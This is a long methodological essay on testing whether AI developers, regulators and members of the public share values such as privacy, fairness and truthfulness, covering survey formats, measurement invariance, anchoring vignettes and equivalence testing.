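A tester can cite this study's ratings to argue that developers and the public diverge, or four of its five trade-offs to argue that they converge. Later researchers' descriptions of the study also vary with the task they draw on. The review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that the public prioritises transparency, accountability and privacy more than practitioners do. Those three values have the largest gaps in the ratings. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) reports that the public emphasised safety, privacy and performance, which is closer to the results of the top-five task. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader who saw only these summaries might think they came from different surveys.

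*From Values to Frameworks* points out that the survey didn't reveal how respondents reached their answers, and explores this through interviews with practitioners who work on AI agents. Such interviews can suggest why an engineer puts fairness first, but researchers would need to interview the public too to find out whether they reason differently.

### Later comparisons between groups

Later studies compare similar groups, but they ask different questions, so they don't replicate the 2022 results.

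The study closest in design, by Yamani and colleagues, gave the three tasks to language models instead of people. It therefore isn't evidence about whether stakeholders share values, but it clearly shows how much the format matters. Eight models picked safety for their top five in 98% of runs and usually left out performance. When the same models rated seven values in context, performance came first and safety second to last. In a fourth task, the models ranked requirements for a piece of software by priority, and the ranking often didn't match the values the models had favoured before. A tester could give this task to human developers, since deciding which requirement to build first is part of their job.

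*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a survey of 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. It asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% against and 31% in favour among practitioners.

A majority of each group gave the same answer, but this doesn't meet the template's standard for convergence, because fewer than 80% of practitioners gave it and the gap between the groups is 26 points. Allowing for sampling error, the true gap could be anywhere from about 14 to 38 points. Recruitment adds further uncertainty, because the researchers found participants through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey responses.

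The question asks how values apply, so it can't show which value divides the groups. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find getting permission burdensome, or may benefit financially from training without it. They didn't test either explanation. A trade-off question could help, such as whether companies should still need consent if it doubled the cost of the model. If the groups differ only when consent is expensive, practitioners may value it but give more weight to the cost.

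In a Welsh survey, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, most members of the public said patients should be able to refuse the use of AI in their own care, and most health professionals said clinicians should be able to refuse to use it in their own practice. Agreement appears stronger here, but each group was answering about its own right to refuse, so the survey doesn't show what either group thinks should happen when a patient refuses AI that her doctor wants to use.

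Studies of developers alone can show whether it makes sense to treat them as one group. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including managers, developers and quality assurance staff, and found that familiarity with AI ethics principles varied with role and region. But familiarity with principles doesn't measure how much people prioritize them, since an engineer who has never read a guideline may still refuse to ship a discriminatory model.

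### Conjoint experiments in several countries

The largest recent experiments compare countries instead of stakeholder groups. They are useful here because they make people choose and show how much answers vary within a single group.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* asked 829 people in the US, China, Germany and Australia to make 11 choices, each between two AI systems. Each system had four of the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues found in guidelines. Roughly a third of the participants imagined a medical system, a third a system for assessing loans, and a third an educational system.

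Privacy came first overall with a coefficient of 0.23, followed by justice and fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). Solidarity, the baseline, had a coefficient of zero. The formula above gives a 56% chance that people choose a system offering privacy over an otherwise identical one offering solidarity, which is a weak preference for the most popular of 11 principles. For loans, justice and fairness overtook privacy.

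The average also hides sharp differences. The researchers used a statistical method that sorts people into classes with similar choices, and found four:

| Class | Share of participants | Coefficient for privacy | Probability of choosing privacy over solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 1.57 | 83% |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | 0.67 | 66% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 0.24 | 56% |
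| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 0.01 | 50% |

If we weight each coefficient by the size of its class, the privacy-centric 13% account for about 60% of the total for privacy. Without them, privacy would drop from first place to sixth, and justice and fairness would lead. This calculation is rough, because coefficients from different classes aren't strictly comparable. Still, it would be misleading to say users agree that privacy comes first.

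The largest class showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. The study suggests that these people trust institutions to oversee AI. They may instead have found the descriptions too vague or clicked without paying much attention. Either would produce the same near-zero coefficients, and the only attention check came before the choices began.

People in China were more likely to belong to this class, and their coefficient for privacy was 0.08, compared with 0.37 in Australia. This may reflect different values, but the researchers also recruited the Chinese participants through a different online platform from everyone else, and these participants were on average about ten years younger than the Americans.

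Kieslich and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Germany in 2021. On average, respondents gave most of the principles similar weight, but the researchers sorted people into five clusters with different priorities. The largest cluster, with 31%, cared about all the principles, while another, with 24%, was largely indifferent. The other three cared mainly about safety and privacy, about fairness and accuracy, or about keeping humans in control.

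These clusters are less reliable than they look. The researchers estimated eight numbers for each person (one for each principle and a starting level) from only eight ratings. Such a model fits even careless answers perfectly, so some of the differences between people will be noise. They also removed 104 people who gave every system the same rating. That is reasonable if those people weren't paying attention, but some may have been indifferent, in which case the 24% is too low.

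Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They asked people to choose between proposed AI regulations. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or technology companies, and was either national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The other two features made about a quarter as much difference.

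The twelve-point difference understates the preference for safety. If the researchers assigned the features independently, both proposals had the same objective in half of the pairs, so safety could not decide between them. The safety-first proposal would then have won about 62% of the time when the objectives differed. That is a share of choices, so it doesn't show that 62% of the public prefers safety, and it is well below an 80% threshold.

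Respondents in all seven countries leaned towards safety. The preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US and weakest in China, where it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072). People with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job favoured safety less strongly than others. Many developers and regulators fit that description, so a gap between them and the public could be partly due to class rather than their role in AI.

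The study concludes that major powers' policies don't match what citizens want, especially in the US. But it compares citizens' choices with governments' policies, and its experiment didn't include regulators. An American regulator might choose the same proposals as the public and still have to carry out a policy that puts innovation first.

### Which formats to use

For the claim that developers, loan officers, supervisors and applicants share values about lending, no single format is enough. A reasonable set would be:

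1. *Ratings of each value*, to test endorsement. The tester needs them because the relative formats can't show whether a group cares about any of the values.
2. *Best-worst scaling*, to test ranking. With four values or fewer, a full ranking is simpler.
3. *Trade-off questions with stated amounts*. Every group considers the same losses, for example 2, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points of accuracy, and the tester records the largest loss each person accepts.
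4. *Case judgements*, to test application, with the same facts for every group and at least one hard case.

All four formats should concern the same lending system, because the scenario can affect answers more than the respondent's role does. A conjoint experiment could replace the second and third formats if its features are expressed as amounts. But it needs many respondents to reveal clusters, so it would suit loan applicants better than a supervisor with 60 relevant staff.

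At least one question format has to make people give up something they value, because the claim of shared values matters most when values conflict. A bank needs to know whether its engineers and customers, who may both like privacy, would make the same decision when protecting it makes the algorithm less accurate. Trade-off questions can also correct a false impression of disagreement. Practitioners in the 2022 study looked less committed to privacy than the public when they rated it, but both groups put privacy before performance when they had to choose.

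The sacrifices in these surveys are hypothetical, and they usually fall on someone else. Jakesch and colleagues asked what developers should do, so a loan applicant could recommend privacy without thinking about her own chance of a loan. The tester can make the choice personal by asking whether she would accept a slightly higher interest rate if the bank collected less data about her. An engineer might be asked about delaying a release to protect privacy. The answers would show how firmly each group holds the value, but the groups can be compared directly only on questions that ask them to give up the same thing.

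## Checking that words and scales mean the same to each group

Different groups may understand the same survey questions differently. A developer and a loan applicant may both value "transparency" but mean different things by it. They may also use the rating scale differently. Suppose they care equally that the bank sends rejected applicants a letter of explanation, but the developer never gives anything full marks. He answers 4 out of 5 and the applicant answers 5, so the survey shows a difference in values where there is none.

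Ratings can also hide real differences in values, because a group that cares less about privacy but gives high ratings freely can look as committed to it as a group that cares more. The tester can ask people what they mean by a word, but differences in scale use are harder to find because few people know how their idea of a 4 compares with anyone else's.

### What people mean by "truthful"

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed how 1,500 people from 75 countries described their ideal AI in their own words. The descriptions come from PRISM, a dataset that combines a survey with participants' conversations with language models. One survey question asked people to imagine instructing a model how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences the traits it should always show and anything they didn't want to see.

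One researcher coded every answer against about 50 values, recording whether the person wanted the value, rejected it, had mixed feelings or didn't mention it. The list came mostly from an existing framework based on Schwartz's theory of basic values, which psychologists often use to compare cultures. People asked for truthfulness most often (49% of people), followed by helpfulness and friendliness (23%), usefulness and politeness (22% each), and protection from harm (21%).

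When people explained what they meant by truth, they described different things:

- *Verified facts.* Many asked for correct or accurate information, sometimes adding that the AI should be neutral.
- *All sides.* Some wanted the AI to collect all the available facts and views so that users could form their own opinions.
- *Authoritative sources.* Others wanted it to cite reliable sources, preferably ones that reflect a consensus of experts.
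- *Scientific process.* A smaller group referred to science, peer review or fact-checking.
- *Unpopular views.* Some wanted knowledge even if people dislike it, and told the AI to reject political correctness or censorship.

An AI can sometimes satisfy these meanings together by citing experts and mentioning who disagrees with them. The meanings conflict when experts agree and a minority disputes the consensus. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda. That user and someone who trusts expert consensus could both ask for a truthful AI but want opposite answers.

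Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's claim that the 49% define truthfulness differently goes further than their evidence. Most of those people used only words like "factual" or "accurate" and didn't define truth. The paper shows that rival meanings exist but doesn't count how many people held each one, so they could be common or rare.

People disagreed openly about some other values. Human-like behaviour came up in 15% of the answers. Of the people who mentioned it, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. Some wanted to feel they were talking to a real person, while others found that creepy or worried that AI would replace human relationships. Guardrails, the restrictions on what a model will say, came up in 11% of the answers. About two thirds of the people who mentioned them wanted them, and about a quarter rejected them, often as censorship. A tester is much less likely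 to mistake these splits for consensus than the split over truth, because the two sides say they want different things.

The percentages are less certain than the range of meanings. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders' agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.49). They disagreed especially about helpfulness, so the 23% depends heavily on who did the coding. A language model that coded all the answers applied the codes more freely, so its counts were higher, but nine of its ten most frequent values were also in the main coder's top ten. The main coder had seen the model's results before she finished her own coding, so this overlap isn't fully independent support.

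The answers were also short, averaging 40 words, so they show what first came to mind, and participants may have held values they didn't mention. Only 2% of them asked for privacy, whereas over 60% of the US public in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues picked it from a list as one of their top five values. The samples differed, but most of that gap probably comes from the list, which reminded people that privacy was an option.

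All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and according to the paper, only one of their countries was in Africa and two were in South America. The study doesn't compare developers or regulators with anyone else, so it can't show that stakeholder groups use "truthful" differently. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and about 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. Developers tend to be highly educated, so a gap between them and the public on these values could be due to education rather than their role in AI.

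### "Accessibility" in three countries

*Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 76 laypeople in Nigeria, Japan and Germany. Each of the 14 groups discussed generative AI in education, public services or the arts. Over several hours, participants listed possible consequences, assessed the risks and benefits, and described a future they would want.

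Groups in Nigeria, Japan and Germany wanted AI to make something accessible to everyone. In education, the Nigerian groups hoped AI would help learners and teachers get better results from the existing school system despite its limitations. The Japanese and German groups wanted AI to tailor lessons to each learner's needs and pace. A company could therefore please all of these groups by promising "accessible education" but disappoint some of them with the product.

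Groups also wanted AI itself to be accessible. Hohendanner and colleagues report that the Nigerian groups focused on affordable tools and better internet connections, while the Japanese and German groups focused on digital skills. But in their summary of the groups' requirements, German groups also mentioned cost and equipment, and groups in all three countries mentioned digital skills. The groups in each country therefore differed more in emphasis than in what they meant by access.

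"Accessibility" is also the researchers' label. The groups worked in their local languages, a separate team coded the material from each country, and the teams then merged their codes. Participants may never have used one word for all these wishes. So the study is stronger evidence that a researcher's category can combine different values than it is that laypeople misunderstand each other. The groups also discussed different topics, with all five Nigerian groups choosing education but only two of the five German groups doing so.

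Many surveys print a definition beside each value to prevent misunderstandings, but this helps only if the definition excludes rival meanings. According to the definitions reprinted in *From Values to Frameworks*, Jakesch and colleagues told respondents that a fair AI system "treats all people equally" and "works equally well for everyone", whatever their race or gender. In the lending case, a supporter of equal treatment could endorse the first phrase and a supporter of equal impact the second, so both might read the same definition and rate fairness as extremely important. The separate labels that help to identify Gallie's contested concepts would show whether they disagree.

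### When groups use a scale differently

Even if everyone means the same thing by "privacy", they may turn their views into numbers differently. Researchers often describe a rating with a simple model:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error.

The *underlying value* is how strongly a person holds the value, which nobody can observe directly. The *loading* is how much the answer rises when the underlying value rises by one unit. The *intercept* is the answer we would expect from someone whose underlying value is zero, so a group that tends to rate everything highly has a high intercept. The *error* is everything else that affects the answer, such as carelessness or a bad mood.

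A question has *measurement invariance* if its loading and intercept are the same in every group. People who hold the value equally strongly then give the same answer on average, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose that applicants and developers hold privacy equally strongly, with an average of 2 on the underlying scale, and that the loading is 0.8 in both groups. The intercept is 2.7 for applicants but 2.4 for developers. If the errors average out to zero, the mean ratings on a five-point scale are:

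applicants: 2.7 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.3

developers: 2.4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0

The survey shows a gap of 0.3 points between groups with identical values. A bigger sample would only make it look more certain that their values differ. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9, the gap would be about five times its standard error, which is highly statistically significant.

Jakesch and colleagues found a gap of about this size between practitioners' and the public's ratings of privacy. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the groups valued privacy differently or merely used the scale differently.

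### Testing for measurement invariance

To test for invariance, the tester needs several questions about each value, because the answers to a single question can't separate the intercept from the underlying value. For privacy in lending, she might ask how important it is that the bank collects little data, asks for consent, deletes old records and doesn't sell information. She then fits the model to both groups at once and makes it stricter in three steps. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of job strain, explains what each step permits:

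| Level | What must be the same in each group | What the tester can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which value | Only the overall structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the value relates to other things, such as whether people who value privacy more are less likely to use chatbots |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | How strongly each group holds the value on average |

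The configural level would fail if developers saw consent as a legal formality with little to do with privacy. The metric level would fail if the loading were 0.8 for applicants and 0.4 for developers, because the same increase in concern would raise developers' ratings half as much. The scalar level fails in the worked example if only some of the privacy questions have lower intercepts for developers. All three levels must hold to support a claim that one group cares more about privacy than another.

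Researchers judge each level by how well the model fits the data. The fit is better when the comparative fit index (CFI) is closer to 1 and two measures of misfit, the RMSEA and the SRMR, are closer to 0. The job strain study required a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.08 at the configural level. At the later levels, researchers usually check how much the fit worsens. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* allows the CFI to fall by 0.010 and the RMSEA to rise by 0.015. It allows the SRMR to rise by 0.030 at the metric level and 0.010 at the scalar level. It also notes that there is no consensus on which measures or limits are best.

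This matters in practice. *Numeracy and COVID-19*, a study that compared people in several countries, reported these results:

| Level | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.993 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Metric | 0.992 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| Scalar | 0.983 | 0.055 | 0.047 |

The metric level easily meets the limits used in the oral health study. At the scalar level, the CFI falls by 0.009 and the RMSEA rises by 0.015, both just within the limits, but the SRMR rises by 0.011, just over its limit. *Measurement Invariance of Screening Measures of Anxiety, Depression, and Level of Functioning*, a study of older Americans in four languages, allows the RMSEA to rise by only 0.01, so the scalar level would fail under that limit too. A tester who chose the limits after seeing these figures could report whichever result she preferred.

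Small changes in fit also mean little if the model fits badly to begin with. *Psychometric evaluation of the Australian interprofessional socialisation and valuing scale* compared health practitioners with students and concluded that the scale worked the same way for both, because the CFI fell by only 0.002 and then 0.005. But the CFI started at 0.840, well below 0.90. The study called the fit good on other measures, but the model would have failed at the configural level by the job strain study's standard.

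If only the scalar level fails, the tester can look for the question responsible. For example, developers may rate "doesn't sell information" lower because they think the law already forbids it, but answer the other three questions as applicants do. The tester can then let that question's intercept differ between the groups and compare the groups on the other three. This approach is called partial invariance.

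However, the test can detect that a group treats some questions differently from others, but not that it rates every question lower by the same amount. Suppose that developers' intercepts are 0.3 lower on all four privacy questions. A model that gives both groups the same intercept of 2.7, but gives developers an underlying average of 1.625 instead of 2, fits just as well, because 2.7 + 0.8 × 1.625 and 2.4 + 0.8 × 2 both equal 4.0. The scalar level passes, and the tester wrongly concludes that developers care less about privacy.

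### Centring on each person's mean

If one group rates everything lower, a simple correction is to subtract each person's average rating from each of her ratings. Suppose an applicant rates fairness and privacy at 5 and accuracy and speed at 4. Her average is 4.5, and subtracting it gives centred scores of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A developer who rates fairness and privacy at 4 and accuracy and speed at 3 has an average of 3.5 and the same centred scores. The two now appear to have the same priorities, although the developer's ratings were one point lower.

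Centring changes the picture considerably in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, in which practitioners gave lower ratings to most values. On average, their ratings were about a quarter of a step lower than the public's on the five-point scale. Subtracting that average from each gap gives a rough idea of what would remain:

| Value | Practitioners compared with public, in steps | After centring |
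|---|---|---|
| Accountability | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Transparency | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Privacy | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| Safety | −0.23 | +0.02 |
| Fairness | −0.23 | +0.02 |
| Performance | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Autonomy | +0.02 | +0.27 |

The gap on fairness disappears and the gap on privacy shrinks to less than a tenth of a step. The groups had hardly differed on autonomy, but it now shows the largest difference. Practitioners may give autonomy a higher priority than the public does, or they may just have given it the same rating as the public while rating everything else more strictly.

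Centred scores add up to zero for each person, so one value's score can rise only if another's falls. They also depend on which values are on the list, because adding a value that everyone rates highly would lower the centred scores of all the others. Like picks and rankings, centred scores can therefore test priorities but not endorsement.

The more serious problem is that centring also removes any real difference in overall concern. The centred scores would be the same whether practitioners used the scale more strictly or thought that nearly all of these values mattered less. Trade-offs between two values on the list don't settle this either, since someone who cares half as much about both would make the same choice. The tester needs to compare the values with something outside the list, such as money. She could ask each group how much more a loan should cost if the bank collects less data,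 and how much more if it explains its decisions. If developers would accept only half the increase that applicants would in both cases, they probably care less about both values, unless money matters less to applicants.

### Practical checks, in order

The cheapest check is the *cognitive interview*, done before the survey. A group member answers the draft questions while thinking aloud, and the interviewer asks what she took the words to mean, what situation she imagined and why she chose 4 instead of 5. A dozen interviews in each group can reveal that a misunderstanding exists, but not how common it is. For example, a loan applicant might say that an "accurate" algorithm is one that has her correct income on file, while a developer means one that predicts who will repay. The tester can then replace "accurate" with "correctly predicts who will repay". The tester should interview people from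 every group, because a question that is clear to developers can still confuse applicants.

Next, the survey should ask respondents for *open definitions* before they see anyone else's. The tester might ask, "What would a bank have to do for its lending algorithm to be fair?" As the PRISM answers show, many people will offer only a synonym, so a follow-up should ask for an example of an unfair decision. Two people should code all the answers with the same codebook. They should not know which group each answer came from, because a coder who expects applicants to favour equal impact may read it into ambiguous answers. The coders should report their agreement for each meaning separately, since an overall kappa can hide poor agreement on the one distinction that matters.

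*Anchoring vignettes* then deal with differences in how groups use the scale, including the uniform shift that an invariance test can't detect. Respondents rate how important privacy is to themselves and to a few imaginary people, all on the same scale. One vignette might read, "Ben prefers lenders that ask for little data, but he would share his bank statements for a slightly cheaper loan." Everyone reads the same description of Ben, so if developers rate him lower than applicants do, they are probably stricter with the scale. Suppose developers give Ben 3.4 and themselves 4.0, while applicants give him 3.7 and themselves 4.3. Both groups place themselves 0.6 points above Ben, so the 0.3-point gap in their self-ratings is no evidence of different values.

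The tester can also record only whether each person places herself below, level with or above each character. With three characters in a clear order, this gives seven possible positions, which don't depend on how she uses the numbers.

Vignettes depend on two assumptions. People have to judge themselves by the same standard as the characters, which they may not do if they want to look good. They also have to understand the characters in the same way as each other. A developer who knows how much a bank can infer from its customers' statements may think Ben is giving up a great deal, while an applicant thinks he is giving up very little. If many people in one group put the characters in the wrong order, the vignettes need rewriting.

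Finally, *shared test cases* show whether people's definitions match their judgements. Each case should fit one meaning of a word but not another. For fairness, the bank might apply one threshold to everyone but turn away creditworthy people from a protected group more often than other creditworthy people. The tester asks whether this is fair before asking what the bank should do, because someone may think it unfair but still prefer it to the alternatives. If 80% of each group defines fairness as equal treatment but most applicants call this case unfair, the definitions didn't reliably show what applicants mean by fairness.

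A case about truthfulness has to state which claims are true. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found factual claims in 12 of them. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and in two conversations the user had chosen the reply with the most mistakes. Those users may have valued truth as much as anyone else but missed the errors. A tester who treated their choices as their definition of truth would be measuring their knowledge instead.

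### The same value defended by different reasoning

People who pass all of these checks may still support a value for different reasons, which matters if the claim is that their agreement will last. *From Values to Frameworks* reports half-hour interviews with 11 practitioners who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little supervision. Everyone discussed the same three scenarios. In one, an agent assigns jobs to field workers and turns out to favour men, younger people and people without children. The interviewer made each scenario harder in stages and asked participants to justify their answers.

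Most participants rarely mentioned values such as fairness or privacy. The study sorted their arguments into three types. *Customer-centric* arguments appealed to the law, business interests and the customer's right to decide. *Design-centric* arguments relied on safeguards and human oversight. *Ethics-centric* arguments appealed to moral duties that go beyond the law.

Two software engineers show how much the reasoning can matter. One argued that responsibility lies with the people who use a tool, and asked whether a note-taking program would be at fault if he used it to plan a robbery. The other said an agent can make suggestions but a human has to make the final decision. Both would probably agree with the statement "People should remain responsible for what AI does". But the first engineer's argument leaves customers to decide how to use the product, while the second's would require the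 company to add a step where a person approves each decision.

People's reasons for supporting a limit can also suggest when they would stop supporting it. One product manager usually argued from customers' interests but made an explicitly ethical argument when asked about limits on an aggressive sales agent. According to the study, the manager did so only because ethics happened to coincide with the long-term interests of the company and its customers. If aggressive selling became profitable in the long term, the manager might stop supporting the limits, while a colleague who thought such selling was wrong would still support them. In Rawls's terms, the manager's support would be closer to a truce than to an overlapping consensus.

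This evidence is suggestive at best. The study did not compare people's reasons for holding the same value, so it can't show how often those reasons differ. It had no second coder, and it says that some answers could fit more than one type. For example, it describes an engineering manager as consistently customer-centric but also quotes the same manager to illustrate design-centric reasoning.

A tester could adapt the method by interviewing people from all four groups who gave the same verdict on a test case. If developers, loan officers, supervisors and applicants all say that a person should review every rejected loan application, she can ask each of them why, and then whether they would still want the review if the facts were different. Someone who wants it because the law requires it should no longer want it if the law changes, and someone who wants it because algorithms make mistakes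 should no longer want it if the algorithm becomes more reliable than the reviewer. An applicant who thinks that a person owes her an explanation should still want the review in both cases.

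## Calculating whether the groups agree

Once the tester has checked that the questions mean the same to every group, she can compare the answers. Suppose 150 developers and 500 members of the public rate the importance of privacy in automated lending on a five-point scale. The developers average 4.10 and the public 4.02, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in both groups. The difference is not statistically significant on a conventional test (p = 0.34), but this doesn't show that the two groups value privacy equally.

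### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the groups didn't differ. With few respondents, only very large differences are surprising. If the tester had surveyed only 15 developers and 50 members of the public, even a gap of 0.4 points would not have been significant (p ≈ 0.14). So a company that wanted to announce shared values could avoid finding a significant difference by keeping the survey small.

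Lakens, in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often make this mistake. It is especially tempting in surveys of developers, who are hard to recruit.

Lalonde, Cila and colleagues (2017) object to the habit in cross-cultural psychology of looking only for differences, which they call inherently divisive. They first propose that researchers start to highlight similarities, even if the only evidence for them is that no statistical difference appeared. That would be a mistake, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that groups are similar. Their second proposal, to test for equivalence, is much better.

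### The equivalence test

An equivalence test starts by assuming a difference at least as large as some margin that matters, whereas a standard significance test assumes no difference. It shows equivalence only if the data rule out a difference that large (Lakens, 2016). Medical researchers use such tests to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than the existing one.

The most common version consists of two one-sided tests. Suppose the tester fixed a margin of 0.2 points before collecting the data. The standard error of the difference is

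0.9 × √(1/150 + 1/500) ≈ 0.084.

The first test asks whether the data rule out that developers rate privacy at least 0.2 points higher than the public:

(0.08 − 0.20) / 0.084 ≈ −1.43, so p ≈ 0.076.

The second asks whether they rule out that developers rate it at least 0.2 points lower:

(0.08 + 0.20) / 0.084 ≈ 3.34, so p < 0.001.

Both tests have to succeed at the 5% level to show that the groups agree, and the first one doesn't. The data are compatible with no difference and with a difference large enough to matter, so it is undecided whether the groups agree.

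The tester can get the same answer from a confidence interval. The groups are equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at one end. Here it runs from about −0.06 to 0.22, so its upper end is just outside the margin.

If the samples were four times as large and the means stayed the same, the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.15. That is inside the margin, so the tester could conclude that the groups are equivalent. With samples ten times the original size, the groups would still be equivalent, but the difference would also be statistically significant. The tester would have shown that a difference exists and that it is too small to matter.

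### Planning the sample

Even if developers and the public had valued privacy exactly equally, the original survey would have had only about a 54% chance of showing equivalence. An 80% chance would require about 350 people in each group. Halving the equivalence margin from 0.2 to 0.1 would quadruple this to about 1,400.

Adding more people to the larger group helps little. If the tester had surveyed everyone in the country but still only 150 developers, and had found the same means, the interval would have ended at 0.201, slightly outside the margin. The size of the smallest group therefore largely determines how precisely the tester can compare the groups, and she should spend her recruitment budget on recruiting from it. A banking supervisor's 60 relevant staff are a partial exception, because the tester can survey nearly all of them.

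### Justifying the margin

The interval in the first example ends just below 0.22, so a tester who chose a margin of 0.25 after seeing it could claim equivalence. She therefore has to publish the margin, with a reason for it, before seeing the results. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* (Lakens, Scheel and Isager, 2018) describes several ways to choose the smallest effect that matters.

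For claims about AI, the best basis for the margin is usually the decision that the result will inform. Suppose a pilot study finds that people who rate privacy 0.2 points higher will, on average, accept losing one more percentage point of accuracy to protect it. If the bank and its supervisor agree that one point would not change the design of the algorithm, then 0.2 is a sensible margin. The margin for a trade-off question is easier to argue about because the answers are already in percentage points of accuracy.

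A weaker approach is to compare the gap between groups with how much one group's average moves when the same people answer again a few weeks later. A gap smaller than that movement is hard to treat as meaningful, but a larger one could still be unimportant. The worst reason for choosing a margin is that it is the smallest difference the sample can rule out. It may be the only practical margin, but that doesn't show whether a difference of that size matters.

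Researchers often express equivalence margins in standard deviations, such as 0.2 standard deviations for a "small" effect. But when the members of each group disagree more among themselves, the standard deviation rises, which widens the margin in points and makes it easier to call the groups equivalent. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations is 0.18 points when the standard deviation is 0.9, and 0.36 points when it is 1.8. Setting the margin in points on the scale avoids this problem.

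### Allowing for sampling error in a claim of convergence

To claim convergence from a sample, the tester has to show that both conditions, the threshold and the margin, hold after allowing for chance.

Suppose 85% of 500 applicants and 88% of 150 developers would give up five points of accuracy for a fairer algorithm. The threshold is 80% and the margin is 10 points. The 90% interval for applicants starts at 82.4% and the one for developers at 83.6%, so both groups are above the threshold. The interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 8 points, which is inside the margin, so the groups converge.

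If 84% of the developers sampled had agreed instead, their interval would have started at 79.1%, so the tester could not have claimed that more than 80% of developers in general agreed.

With four groups, the tester compares six pairs, and all six must pass for a value to count as shared. Because of that requirement, she doesn't need a stricter significance level for the six comparisons, but she does need one if she tests 12 values and reports whichever pass. If all 12 true differences were exactly as large as the margin and the tests were independent, she would have a 46% chance of wrongly finding at least one shared value.

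### Which measure answers which question

Two groups can have the same average even if they have no answers in common. For example, if every developer rates privacy at 3, while half of the public rates it at 1 and half at 5, both groups average 3. So the tester has to choose a measure that fits the claim being tested.

#### Rank correlation, for order

Spearman's rank correlation shows whether two groups put values in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. If *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks and there are *n* values, then without ties

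ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose applicants rank fairness first, then accuracy, privacy and speed, while developers rank accuracy first, then fairness, privacy and speed. Two values have each moved by one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. This is a high correlation, even though the groups disagree about which value matters most. The result would also be 0.8 if they disagreed only about the order of privacy and speed, which might matter much less to the bank.

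Longer lists make the problem worse. With ten values, two groups that differ only in the order of the top two have a correlation of 0.99. With short lists, high correlations are common by chance. Two groups that rank four values at random have a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. The tester should report the correlation together with both rankings, and check separately any pair of values that is likely to conflict.

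#### Overlap, for similarity

The overlap of two distributions is the share of answers they have in common. To calculate it, the tester takes the smaller of the two groups' percentages for each possible answer and adds up these smaller percentages. Suppose 20% of developers answer 3, 50% answer 4 and 30% answer 5, while 30% of the public answer 3, 40% answer 4 and 30% answer 5. The overlap is 20% + 40% + 30% = 90%.

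*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) recommends estimating how much two groups' answers overlap from the difference between their means, measured in standard deviations. If the answers in both groups follow a normal curve, they still overlap by 69% when the difference is "large" (0.8 standard deviations), and by 92% when it is "small" (0.2). The paper's example compares trust in science among 2,202 Americans and 911 Yemenis. The Yemenis trusted science more, and the difference was highly statistically significant, but the two groups' responses overlapped by 80%.

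In their data, this shortcut differed from a direct count by only about two percentage points on average. But a direct count is safer, because the shortcut fails badly when a group is split. In the example where all the developers answer 3 and the public divides between 1 and 5, the means are equal, so the shortcut gives an overlap of 100% when the real figure is zero.

Hanel and colleagues also calculate the difference between the medians as a percentage of the scale's range. They call two groups more similar than different if the overlap is above 50% and the median difference is below 50%. This standard is very generous, because two groups could meet it while being 1.3 standard deviations apart, when the average member of the higher-scoring group would score higher than about 90% of the other group.

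High overlap doesn't show that the groups favour the same option, either. If 82% of applicants and 40% of developers would give up accuracy for fairness, the overlap is 40 + 18 = 58%, even though the majorities are on opposite sides.

#### The size of the majority, for agreement within a group

Neither of these measures shows how many people in a group agree. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) argue that many experimental psychologists want to describe what a majority of people do, but think and test in terms of averages. If half of the applicants rate fairness at 5 and privacy at 3, and the other half do the reverse, both values average 4. A report might then conclude that applicants consider the two equally important, though no applicant does. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020) makes a similar objection to research that treats a culture's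 values as those of its average member.

For each group, the tester reports the percentage that gave the most common answer, with its uncertainty interval. For a ranking, she reports how many people put fairness above privacy, rather than the average rank of each.

#### Variance between and within groups

The tester can also split the variation in answers into differences between the groups' averages and differences among members of the same group. In the privacy example, if the two groups were equally large, the difference between the developers' average and the public's would account for only about 0.2% of the variance.

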